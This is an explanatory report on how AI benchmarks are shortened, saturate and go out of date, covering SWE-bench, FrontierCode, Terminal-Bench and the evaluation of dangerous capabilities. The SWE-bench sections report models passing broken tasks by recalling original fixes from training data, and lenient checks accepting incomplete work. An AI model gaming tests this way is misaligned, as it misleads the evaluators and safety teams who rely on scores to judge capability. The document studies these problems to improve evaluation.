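A related method picks representative tasks. If earlier models nearly always passed or failed thirty questions together, one can stand in for all thirty, with thirty times the weight. tinyBenchmarks, from 2024, combined this idea with item response theory. By Hugging Face's account, it reduced the 14,000 questions of MMLU to 100 and reproduced full scores with an error of about 2%. A random sample of 100 questions can have a standard error of up to 5 points, so using earlier models' results clearly helped. But the 2% is the distance from the full benchmark's score, which has its own error. If a short version of the invented benchmark came within 2 points of the full score, the standard error would rise from 3.5 to about 4 points.

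Adaptive testing chooses the tasks during the test. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called ATLAS, which starts with an estimate that the model has average ability. After each answer, it updates the estimate and picks the next question at random from the five most informative ones left. It asks at least 30 questions, then stops when the estimate is precise enough or it has asked 500. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, it used 41 of 5,600 questions, with an average error of 0.157 on an ability scale from about −3 to 3. Across five benchmarks, ATLAS used fewer questions than tinyBenchmarks and had smaller errors.

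Adaptive testing suits quick questions better than long tasks. ATLAS has to wait for each answer before choosing the next question, so a test would take weeks if every attempt took a day. It also needs estimates of question difficulty based on earlier models' answers, and Li and colleagues used more than 3,000 models to produce them. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) points out that a new benchmark may have no such data. It proposes a rule for ending an ordinary evaluation once the results are clear enough, which requires no data from earlier models.

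Evaluators can also screen models cheaply before an expensive run. Flash-HELM, from 2023, tested every model on a small part of HELM and spent the rest of the budget on the best ones. With ten models on the invented benchmark, the evaluators could run each on 50 tasks and only the top three on the other 150. That would cost $19,000 instead of $40,000. But a score from 50 tasks has a standard error of 7 points, so the best model may not score in the top three.

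### Smaller savings on agent tasks

Hugging Face reports that the work behind Flash-HELM cut computing by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking. The saving on agent benchmarks is much smaller, at 2- to 3.5-fold. It comes from *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, which keeps only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents passed. This filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, so the saving is closer to 1.8- to 3.3-fold.

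Agent benchmarks already have few tasks, so a hundredfold cut would leave the invented benchmark with two. Luck also matters more when there are few results, and Wang doubts that a handful of questions can give a reliable signal when each result is so noisy. Shortening a test also doesn't recover the cost of building the full one. Cutting the invented benchmark to a third would save about $2,700 per model, but the designers would already have paid $200,000 for the tasks.

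The filter works well for rankings, which had an average correlation of 0.94 with those from the full benchmarks and never less than 0.87 in the main comparison. Random selections of the same size did about as well on average on some benchmarks, but the correlation for an unlucky selection could be as low as 0.54.

The difficulty filter estimates scores poorly. Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating More with Less*, compared 15 ways of choosing tasks on ten agent benchmarks. With a fifth of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a version of the filter gave the median agent a score 12.6 points away from its score on the full benchmark, compared with 3.3 points for random choice. The filter removes easy tasks that strong agents would have passed, which pulls their scores towards 50%. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* recommends the filter for rankings and advises against reporting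 its raw scores, so this comparison is a little unfair.

Asgari and colleagues sorted tasks into categories, such as by software project and description length, and took tasks from each category in turn. This method did best on five of the ten benchmarks and needs no earlier results. Its median error on SWE-bench Verified was 1.8 points, but on USACO, a set of competitive programming problems, its error was 13.8 points, compared with 4.2 for random choice. An evaluator with a new benchmark can't know in advance whether the method will be accurate, so random choice seems the safer default for estimating a score.

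### Old calibrations and new models

Critics object that shortened tests rely on the strengths and weaknesses of older models. Different tasks may be hard for a new kind of model, and the chosen tasks may then no longer represent the rest.

Several studies support this. *Anchor Points* (2023), an early method for choosing representative questions, predicted results less well for models that behaved unlike those used to choose the questions, and did best when those models came from several families. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025) found that estimates became much worse as the new model's answers agreed less with those of the earlier models. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, short tests built with the best selection method for each benchmark explained 90% of the variation in full scores when the earlier data included agents with the same scaffold, but only 65% when the scaffold was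 new. Rankings were much less affected, with about 90% of pairs still in the right order.

Li and colleagues, however, tested ATLAS on newer models and on model families left out of the calibration, and report that its difficulty estimates carried over reasonably well. Many other checks are weaker than they look. For example, *cua-speedrun* (2026) leaves out one agent at a time, chooses tasks using the others, and compares the left-out agent's score on those tasks with its score on the full set. This is a fair test for an agent similar to the others, but it can't show what happens after a large jump in ability.

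A jump in capability is the most worrying case, because the discarded tasks may be the ones on which a new model stands out. Suppose that 60 of the invented benchmark's tasks were easy for older models, 80 were of medium difficulty and 60 were too hard. The filter keeps only the 80 medium tasks. If a new model passes all of them, and would pass the easy ones too, its score on the full benchmark could be anything from 70% to 100%, depending on the hard tasks it was not given. The short test still shows that the model is better than its predecessors, but not by how much. The size of the improvement may be what matters most to a safety team checking whether a model has crossed a threshold.

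The objection therefore seems strong for absolute scores and new generations of models, but much weaker for ranking similar models. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* recommends a full run after any large jump in capability. Evaluators can check for such a jump cheaply by adding back a few randomly chosen discarded tasks. Running 20 of the 60 hard tasks would cost $400, and if the new model passed several, the full benchmark would be worth paying for.

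## How benchmarks lose the power to tell models apart

A shortened test can miss a jump in ability if it leaves out the hard tasks, and so can a full test once models can solve nearly everything in it. Suppose model A fails 10 of the 200 tasks in the invented benchmark, and model B fails five of the same ten. The models then differ on only five tasks, all in B's favour. If they were equally good, a split that one-sided would still happen about 6% of the time. Running both models costs $8,000, of which $7,800 goes on the 195 tasks where they get the same result.

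As scores approach the ceiling, the room for differences between models shrinks faster than the standard error. The standard error falls from 3.5 points at a score of 50% to 1.5 points at 95%, while the largest possible lead over that score falls from 50 points to five.

One response is to drop the tasks that every leading model solves. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, removed 30 of the 70 research-level physics questions in CritPt v2 because seven leading models had solved them on all five attempts. On the remaining 40, GPT-6 Astra scored 72% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61%. If both would also have solved the other 30, they would score about 84% and 78% on the full set. The shorter test is cheaper and widens the percentage gap, but the models still differ by the same four or five questions.

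### Faulty tasks and the real ceiling

The highest score that a model can honestly reach is often below 100%. Suppose 20 of the 200 coding tasks are unsolvable because their checks demand something that the description never mentions. A perfect model would then score 90%. As models improve, the faulty tasks make up a growing share of their failures:

| Share of fair tasks solved | Score | Failures on fair tasks | Failures on faulty tasks | Share of failures due to faulty tasks |
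|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 90 | 20 | 18% |
| 80% | 72% | 36 | 20 | 36% |
| 95% | 85.5% | 9 | 20 | 69% |
| 99% | 89.1% | about 2 | 20 | over 90% |

If 10% of a benchmark's tasks are faulty and can't be solved, a model that goes from solving 95% of the fair tasks to 99% makes a fifth as many real mistakes, but its score rises by less than four points. Anyone who doesn't know about the faulty tasks will think it still fails 11% of the time.

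The 90% ceiling applies only when a model works out each repair from the information given. A model that remembers the original repair from its training data may supply the missing detail and pass. A score of 93% would therefore be a warning sign, because the model must have passed at least six tasks it should not have been able to solve. Lenient checks can also raise scores by accepting incomplete repairs.

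### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation by comparing the best score on a benchmark, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅. They divide the gap by its standard error and convert the result to a number between 0 and 1:

**R = (s₁ − s₅) / √(s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m)**

**saturation index = e^(−R²)**

Here m is a reduced sample size, equal to the square root of the number of tasks. The index is 1 if the first and fifth models have the same score, and it approaches 0 as the gap between their scores grows relative to the noise. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when the index is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9.

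Suppose the best model scores 90% on the invented benchmark and the fifth scores 87%. If the formula uses the square root of the 200 tasks, about 14, the 3-point gap has a standard error of about 12 points. R is then 0.25 and the index is about 0.94, which counts as very high saturation. If the formula uses all 200 tasks, the standard error is 3.2 points, R is 0.94 and the index is about 0.41, which counts as moderate saturation.

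| First and fifth scores | Tasks | Index with the square root of n | Index with the full n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 87% | 200 | 0.94 | 0.41 |
| 90% and 83% | 200 | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| 43% and 40% | 200 | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| 90% and 87% | 20,000 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| 99.2% and 98.2% (MATH-500) | 500 | 0.92 | 0.14 |

The last row uses real scores that Akhtar and colleagues list for MATH-500, a set of math problems. The top five models were within one point of each other and within two points of a perfect score, so the square root gives the more sensible result here.

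They chose the square root because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and with full sample sizes the largest tests would almost never count as saturated. Some discount seems reasonable, since adding questions doesn't remove errors from grading or wording, but this one is severe. For example, a gap between 90% and 83% on 200 tasks is just over two standard errors by the ordinary formula, enough to be statistically significant, but the index still puts it in the high category.

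The index also doesn't measure how close the scores are to the ceiling. Scores of 43% and 40% give a higher index value than scores of 90% and 87%. Akhtar and colleagues use the term "stagnation" when scores bunch well below the ceiling, and accept that it is often hard to distinguish from saturation. In slides about the study, they give the first version of ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles, as an example of stagnation, which can end when a new type of model arrives.

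The formula also doesn't account for all the models taking the same tasks. If their results correlate at 0.5, as is common, the full-sample index in the first example drops from 0.41 to 0.17.

Akhtar and colleagues tested how much their choices affected the index. When they used the full number of questions instead of its square root, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category, out of five. When they compared the first model with the third instead of the fifth, 48% did. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92 in both cases. The index is therefore better for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

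### Evidence from 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues searched 61 reports that AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025 to find widely used benchmarks. They kept text-only benchmarks with clear scoring, regular use and current results, then added others to fill gaps such as multilingual tests. Of the final 60, 29 had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high.

Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. According to the abstract, saturation rates increase with age, but the trend was not statistically significant. The study may understate the effect because it left out benchmarks without current results, and developers tend to stop running a test once models have solved it.

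Larger tests had lower saturation, and in a regression on many properties, age and test size were the most consistent predictors. But the index is calculated partly from test size, so its association with test size is partly a result of how it is defined. For models scoring 90% and 87%, increasing the test from 200 tasks to 20,000 lowers the index from 0.94 to 0.53. A bigger test can detect smaller gaps, but the standard error formula already shows this without a survey of benchmarks.

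The study's most surprising claim is that keeping test questions private does not prevent saturation. Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. About two of them would be saturated at the overall rate, and about one if privacy halved the risk. Four benchmarks are too few to tell which is true. The claim is still plausible, because hiding the questions doesn't stop models from getting better at the work.

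Tests written by experts were less saturated than other tests of similar age, which may be the most useful result for test designers. Akhtar and colleagues treat this result cautiously because crowdsourced tests were older on average.

### From SWE-bench Verified to SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench, which dates from 2023, is the best-documented case of a benchmark losing its value. Its tasks come from bug reports and change requests that developers had already resolved in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the old code, and its repair must pass tests from the real fix without breaking anything else. Some of these tests rejected correct solutions. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks. It released the 500 that passed review as SWE-bench Verified in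 August 2024.

Verified became a standard figure in model announcements. By February 2026, progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks, OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task.

The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct repair did not need. For example, one set of tests imported a function by a name that the task description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. One task described a single fault, but its tests checked the fixes for three.

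These 138 tasks were not a random sample, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. That share is 82 tasks, or about 16% of the 500. If no model could legitimately solve any of them, the ceiling would be about 84%, only three points above the best score at the time.

Some models passed nearly impossible tasks anyway, including GPT-5.2, which solved 31 of them. On one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the tasks. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both the fix and the details for one task when given only the task's ID number.

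OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor with longer tasks. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* reported that most top models scored over 70% on Verified, but that the best of them, GPT-5, scored only 23.3% on the new test. Eight months later, the best score on its 731 public tasks was 80.3%.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, five months after the company made it. An automatic filter had flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then examined each task in detail, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. Overall, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

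If 30% of the tasks had been unsolvable, no model could have legitimately scored above 70%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed many of the broken tasks. One reason is that some tests were so lenient that they accepted incomplete work. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks in the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review. Because lenient tests raise a score and strict ones lower it, the 80.3% may be too high or too low.

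OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task, so outsiders can't recalculate old scores or check whether the reviewers were too harsh. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) criticises the omission and argues that every published score should come with audit results and a second score on the sounder tasks.

### What replaced SWE-bench

Several tests now share the role that SWE-bench had. According to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE, a set of 113 problems in five programming languages. The problems come from private code to reduce the risk of leaks. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis gave FrontierCode 2.0 the most weight of any coding test in its index, followed by Terminal-Bench 4.0.

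FrontierCode comes from Cognition, a company that sells a coding agent and trains its own models. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote the first version, spending over 40 hours on each task. At $100 an hour, that would be more than $4,000 per task, four times the price in the invented benchmark. The grading measures whether a maintainer would accept the change, and covers design and style as well as correctness. Cognition says that FrontierCode accepts bad solutions 81% less often than SWE-bench Pro.

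The first generation of FrontierCode stopped separating many models while their scores were still far from the maximum. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) compares six models on both generations. Their scores ranged from 47.0% to 54.6% on version 1.1, a spread of less than 8 points, and from 23.9% to 45.5% on version 2.0, a spread of almost 22 points. Cognition's own model, SWE-2, fell from third place to last, so the new version does not seem to favour its maker.

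Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) also shows how much a saturated test can hide differences between models. It lists results for seven models on an older and a newer version of Terminal-Bench, including the four models below.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 4 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-2 | 92.8% | 27.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 91.4% | 55.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.9% | 57.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 88.3% | 21.5% |

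SWE-2 leads GPT-6 Astra by 3 points on the older version of Terminal-Bench but trails it by 31 on the newer one, Terminal-Bench 4.0. The newer version has only 66 tasks, according to Artificial Analysis, but the gap is almost four standard errors even in a simple calculation that ignores the fact that both models attempted the same tasks. Someone who chose between them using the older version would have missed a large difference on harder work.

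Companies also increasingly report results from tests that nobody else can see. Ganhotra's examples include GPT-5.5's score of 73.1% on an internal OpenAI benchmark. OpenAI published the score without explaining what the tasks were or how it had checked them. Outsiders can't audit such tests, whereas anyone could read the SWE-bench tasks.

### How long benchmarks last

Scores on several other difficult benchmarks have risen almost as fast as on SWE-bench Pro:

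| Benchmark | Early score | Later score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro, public tasks | 23.3% | 80.3% | 8 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | under 1% | 70.3% | 8 months |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% | 95.8% | 18 months |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% | 74.2% | 22 months |

ARC Prize, the foundation behind the tests, reported the later ARC-AGI scores in November 2026. They are for GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. Akhtar and colleagues had cited ARC-AGI as one example of an expert-written benchmark that remained unsaturated, so that part of their evidence quickly became outdated.

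Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. Phan and colleagues reported the 8% when they introduced it in early 2025, and Anthropic reported the 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 had tools, so the two scores are not directly comparable. The makers have also released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. In October, Artificial Analysis measured 68% for Claude Opus 5.5, 64% for GPT-6 Astra and 60% for Claude Fable 5.1. These gaps are large enough for the test to remain useful, but only the knowledge questions separate the top two models. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58% on them and GPT-6 Astra scored 50%, while both scored 78% on the reasoning questions.

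Older benchmarks have already dropped out of use. VentureBeat reported that in January 2026 Artificial Analysis removed three familiar tests from its index: MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench and AIME 2025, a mathematics competition that was at most about a year old. GPQA, a graduate-level science test from late 2023, still made up 6% of the index that Artificial Analysis (2026) published in June, but it was gone by October.

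Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) called GPQA "clearly saturated" in May and argued that the usual design for such tests no longer works. That design uses text-only tasks that a program can grade and human experts can solve within hours. Epoch recommends giving up at least one of these features.

Evaluators can use tasks with images. When Epoch's staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models which assembly step first used each part, the best models scored around 40%. Evaluators can also use longer tasks, such as a series of card games, or accept answers that need human judgement, ideally by using an existing grading system. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria as human ones.

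The last option is to set tasks that let models surpass human experts, such as writing the fastest possible program or finding the best possible training method. This seems the best protection against a fixed ceiling, but it suits only work where quality is easy to measure. Epoch concedes that all these options take more time and money than the old approach.

### Ruling out dangerous abilities

Saturation matters most to evaluators who want to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. They choose tasks that any model with the ability should manage. If a model fails them despite serious elicitation, it probably lacks the ability. Once it passes, evaluators can no longer make this argument, and they can't tell from a score near the ceiling whether the model is slightly or far beyond the test.

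Anthropic's safety policy had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Its tests had ruled this out for earlier models, but in early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of those tests. Anthropic instead surveyed 16 of its own researchers, who said the model could not do the job. This is weaker evidence than a failed test, because outsiders can't repeat the survey and the researchers work for the company whose model they were judging.

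METR had similar trouble measuring the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 passed over 80% of METR's tasks, which left few failures to estimate its limit from. METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours, but the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was 60 hours.

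Akhtar and colleagues reply that saturation is not bad in itself. If a test is valid and models reach its ceiling, they have mastered the task. A company that wants routine bugs fixed can learn that several models are good enough and choose the cheapest. A solved test can also be useful in safety work. If a model passes a realistic test of breaking into computer systems, its developer has good reason to add safeguards, even if the test can't measure how much further the ability goes.

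Tasks that are good for ruling out an ability are often poor at proving it. Evaluators choose them because a model with the ability should find them easy, but a model without it may pass them too. Someone who can't answer basic questions about virology is unlikely to be able to make a virus, but many people who can answer them couldn't make one either. Once models saturate such a test, evaluators can no longer use it as evidence that the models are safe, and the high scores are only weak evidence that they are dangerous.

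A positive result is also reliable only if the tasks are sound. In their slides, Akhtar and colleagues call saturation on a flawed benchmark the worst case because it creates false confidence that the question is settled. The 80.3% score on SWE-bench Pro is a poor guide to both what models can do and what they can't.

New benchmarks with low scores only partly restore the ability to rule out dangerous abilities, because a low score rules one out only if the test measures something that the ability requires. Claude Opus 5.5 scored only 46% on FrontierCode 2.0, but a solution can lose marks there for poor design, and malicious code can work without being well designed.

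Regulators may find it harder than companies to replace their tests. Akhtar and colleagues warn in the slides that fixed lists of benchmarks in AI governance often can't change as fast as the benchmarks lose their value. A rule that lists particular tests could therefore keep requiring scores that no longer separate a safe model from a dangerous one.

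## How results go out of date when the world or the tested system changes

A benchmark can go out of date while models still score far below the maximum. SelfAware, a 2023 question set, gives China as the world's most populous country. India has since overtaken it, so a model that correctly answers "India" is marked wrong.

In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) measured how often stored answers were out of date in SelfAware and four older benchmarks. They picked out the questions whose answers change over time, searched the web for current answers and compared them with the stored ones. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of these stored answers no longer matched. The eight language models they tested lost credit for giving an up-to-date answer on 8% to 24% of these questions.

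The effect on a whole benchmark is smaller, because these percentages cover only time-sensitive questions. If a fifth of the questions are time-sensitive and a model loses credit on 20% of those, its score falls by 4 percentage points. A model can also gain points by repeating an outdated answer. Some of the mismatches are probably search errors, since human checkers agreed with the retrieved answers only about 90% of the time.

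A benchmark's age alone is a poor guide to how many of its answers are outdated. In TriviaQA, the oldest of the five, 37% of answers were outdated, compared with 64% in BoolQ, which is two years newer. BoolQ also gives the model passages to read, and these go out of date too. One model's answers matched current facts slightly more often than the stored answers when it had no passages, but matched the stored answers more often, by 12 points, when it did. This matters less if the benchmark is meant to test reading, because the model should then follow the passage.

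### Broken websites and software

Tasks on live websites break when the sites change. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) checked 650 randomly chosen tasks from Mind2Web, a 2023 web benchmark, and found that 47% were either invalid or had an outdated reference route through the site. The share of tasks that are impossible to complete is probably lower, because a model may find a new route.

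Evaluators disagree about what to do with such tasks. WebVoyager has 643 tasks on 15 live websites. *RMSWeb* (2026), a study of training methods for web agents, dropped 55 of them as outdated beyond repair, following the selection used by Browser Use, an open-source web agent. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) objects that many of the tasks Browser Use excluded were merely difficult. If an agent would have failed all 55 and passes 80% of the other 588, dropping them raises its score from 73% to 80%. Another company, Skyvern, rewrote tasks instead. One asked for a chocolate chip cookie recipe with a five-star rating, and the new version accepted 4.5 stars, which is much easier to find.

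Changes to software packages can also make results out of date. *Yesterday's Code, Today's Dependencies* (2026) reports that in an earlier benchmark, TimeMachine-bench, 36.8% of code projects that passed their tests in an old environment failed in a newer one. Both the Python version and the packages changed between the environments, so the figure doesn't show how much each contributed.

*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed study of task breakage, examined Terminal-Bench 2.0. The benchmark's 89 tasks had gone through human review, AI-assisted review and attempts to cheat the checks before release, but 28 still needed repair within months. Twelve of them had broken because something outside the benchmark had changed, such as a package version or a web page. Most of the other problems had been there from the start, and these distorted the scores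 more. Five tasks whose checks rejected valid solutions accounted for about 63% of the total change in pass rates after the repairs.

If tasks in the invented benchmark broke at the same rate, about 27 of the 200 would stop working. A model that used to pass half of all tasks would then score about 43%, even though its ability had not changed. Writing 27 replacements would cost $27,000.

Finding the breakage is much cheaper than that. Buchanan and colleagues rebuild each task and run its reference solution, which is known to be correct, so a failure means the task has a problem. This worked better than asking AI models to label the cause, since cheaper models often disagreed about which tasks had drifted. Running the reference solution misses changes that leave it working, such as a new package that makes the task easier.

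Some designers freeze the environment to avoid this problem. *UniACE* (2026) moved BrowseComp, a web research benchmark, to a local collection of pages after an earlier project had found that dead links or edited pages made many of the benchmark's tasks unsolvable. Freezing keeps scores comparable, but the saved pages gradually become less like the web that people use. RMSWeb uses live sites and tests all its models within the same period, which makes its own comparisons fair but doesn't help anyone who tests another model a year later.

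### Graders and human baselines

A benchmark with an AI grader also depends on a product that its owner can withdraw. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) notes that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon listed it until 10 September. After the April retirement, an evaluator who used the model as a grader had less than five months to find a replacement and compare the two.

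That comparison matters because a new grader can change scores even when the model stays the same. Suppose the invented benchmark used an AI grader, and the replacement grader also accepted one in ten of the attempts that the old one had rejected. A model's score would rise from 50% to 55%. Evaluators who have kept their logs can measure the shift by running both graders on the old attempts, paying only for the grading.

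Human baselines go out of date as people's tools improve. If engineers set the invented benchmark's baseline without AI help, a model that matches it is still as good as an unaided engineer. But a company deciding whether to use the model needs to compare it with engineers as they work now, and many of them use AI. Difficulty ratings can also go out of date. Xue and colleagues rate a web task as easy, medium or hard by how many steps a person needed, so redesigning the website can change the task's rating.

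### Changes behind a product name

An AI company can change a product's model, its standing instructions, its safety filters or the rules for choosing which model answers a request, all without changing the product's name. Abraham and Bucknall traced DeepSeek's release notes and found that it kept the API name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that a single refresh raised V4 Flash's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 61.8% in the preview version to 82.7%.

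DeepSeek planned to send requests for V4 Pro to the newer V4.1 Flash from 14 September 2026, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026). A day later the company dropped the plan in response to users, IT之家 reported in *DeepSeek将继续提供V4 Pro API调用服务* (2026). If the plan had gone ahead, anyone who repeated a V4 Pro evaluation from 14 September onward would have tested a different model under the old name.

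DeepSeek announced that change, but providers may not announce others. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints for unannounced changes. Each endpoint is one model served by one company. Every hour, the researchers sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible next tokens. These probabilities vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared each day's average with the next day's and flagged only very large jumps.

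They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints in just over four months. That was about 15% of the endpoints they followed, and they followed each for less than three months on average because many were tracked for only part of the period. The rate ranged from more than two changes a year per endpoint at one company to none at OpenAI. No company confirmed a change, though one said it makes changes regularly. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, so some of the changes may have had little effect on capability.

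The method is useful mainly as a cheap alarm. Hourly monitoring costs about $0.14 a year per endpoint at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared with $332 for repeatedly asking 100 algebra questions. An evaluator can wait for an alarm before paying $4,000 to rerun the invented benchmark. But only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on a large marketplace for models returned the probabilities it needs.

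Abraham and Bucknall examined nine AI companies and found that none gave outsiders a way to check that the model answering their requests was the one in the safety report. All nine offered dated or versioned model names, and seven published safety measurements. But OpenAI's report on GPT-5, for example, uses product-line names, while its API offers dated versions. Six of the nine companies also have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could be read as restricting it. One person did the scoring and a co-author checked the evidence, so individual scores are less certain than the overall pattern.

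Checking whether a model has changed since it was tested seems technically possible. Replicate, a company that hosts models, labels each version with a code calculated from its contents, so evaluators can later confirm that a version is the same one they tested. This check is harder for a product made of many parts that change separately.

Anthropic had trouble detecting such changes in its own product. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes in March and April 2026 that made its coding agent worse while the model names stayed the same:

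- The company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make responses faster.
- A bug made the agent keep discarding its earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for over an hour.
- A new instruction told the model to keep its text short.

The changes didn't affect the API, so an outsider testing the models there would have found nothing wrong. Anthropic's own evaluations also failed to reproduce the problems at first. The bug would be easy to miss in a benchmark, because an automated attempt rarely pauses for an hour. Weeks of testing the new instruction showed no loss, and only a broader set of evaluations later revealed a 3% drop on one test. Reliably detecting a 3-point drop would take about 2,200 tasks like those in the invented benchmark, even if both versions were run on the same tasks.

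### How long a failure counts as evidence

People keep developing better scaffolds and running models with larger budgets after an evaluation has finished. A finding that a model can't do something therefore becomes less reliable over time, even if the model doesn't change.

Buchanan and colleagues measured how large the change can be. Under Terminal-Bench's standard time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points lower with Terminus-2, the benchmark's basic scaffold, than with Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent. When they allowed up to 32 times as long, most of the gap disappeared. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Someone who tested only with Terminus-2 under the standard limits would have concluded that GPT-5.4 couldn't do many tasks that it could finish with more time.

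Extra time does not fix every failure. The small open models in the same study levelled off well below a perfect score, although few of the larger models' attempts still ran out of time. A failure that persists at 32 times the normal time limit is stronger evidence than one caused by a timeout, and should stay valid for longer.

Evaluators rarely reach such a plateau on the longest tasks. When Adamczewski spoke on the Epoch AI podcast, the best models were still failing the hardest MirrorCode tasks after hundreds of millions of tokens or more. He was very uncertain, but his best guess was that more tokens alone would let them finish programs of about 100,000 lines. He also mentioned an experiment in which Nicholas Carlini had Anthropic's models write a compiler, a program that translates code for a computer to run. Adamczewski had the impression that Carlini stopped it largely on gut feeling,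 or perhaps because he had planned to spend only $20,000. Whether a model fails such a test therefore depends partly on when the evaluator stops it.

A safety team can allow for later improvements by leaving a margin. If it considers a score of 60% dangerous and expects better scaffolds to add up to 20 points, it can't rule out that a model scoring 45% today will reach the dangerous level while people are still using it. The size of the margin is a guess about future tools. The margin matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, because their developers can't withdraw them when a better scaffold appears.

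### When developers have to test again

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to update their risk report when they have reason to think their case for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". This can result from changes to the model or changes around it. The code's examples include further training, new tools, more computing power per request and better evaluation methods. For their most capable models, companies must also update the report at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model has not changed.

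The six-month rule is clear, but "materially" leaves much to the company's judgment. Abraham and Bucknall found that governance frameworks often use such words without saying how large a change in behaviour has to be. The European Commission's guidelines give a threshold in computing power, but it mainly covers fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). A new system prompt or safety filter uses almost no training computation. In practice, six of the nine companies document substantial re-evaluation for major releases, which are the easiest changes to notice.

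Abraham and Bucknall propose that what companies must do after a change should depend on the kind of change. A capability gain beyond a set threshold would require a full re-evaluation, a measurable drift in behaviour would require updated documents, and a change to a component such as the system prompt would require a public log entry. They don't specify the thresholds, and they admit that companies could tune their products to the reference tests. Applying the thresholds would also require large tests, because with only 200 tasks, a rule that required re-evaluation after a 5-point gain would often miss such a gain.

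After the problems in spring 2026, Anthropic adopted a more specific rule for Claude Code, promising to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt. These evaluations would probably have caught the instruction to write less, but not necessarily the bug in idle sessions.

### Tests with new questions

LiveCodeBench collects programming problems from contests and records when each one appeared, so evaluators can score a model using only problems newer than its training data. This also helps them check for contamination. LiveBench regularly adds new questions in subjects such as mathematics, coding and reasoning. Buchanan and colleagues point out that a benchmark with new questions still needs maintenance, because old questions can break after release.

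Renewing a benchmark is expensive when its tasks are hard to write. Replacing a quarter of the invented benchmark every three months would cost $200,000 a year, as much as building it. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026), a test of web research, plans to update its questions only once a year because suitable new facts are scarce and the questions are expensive to produce. At each update, the designers will remove questions that most of the strongest models can answer without the web. As models improve, this filter may also make each edition harder than the last.

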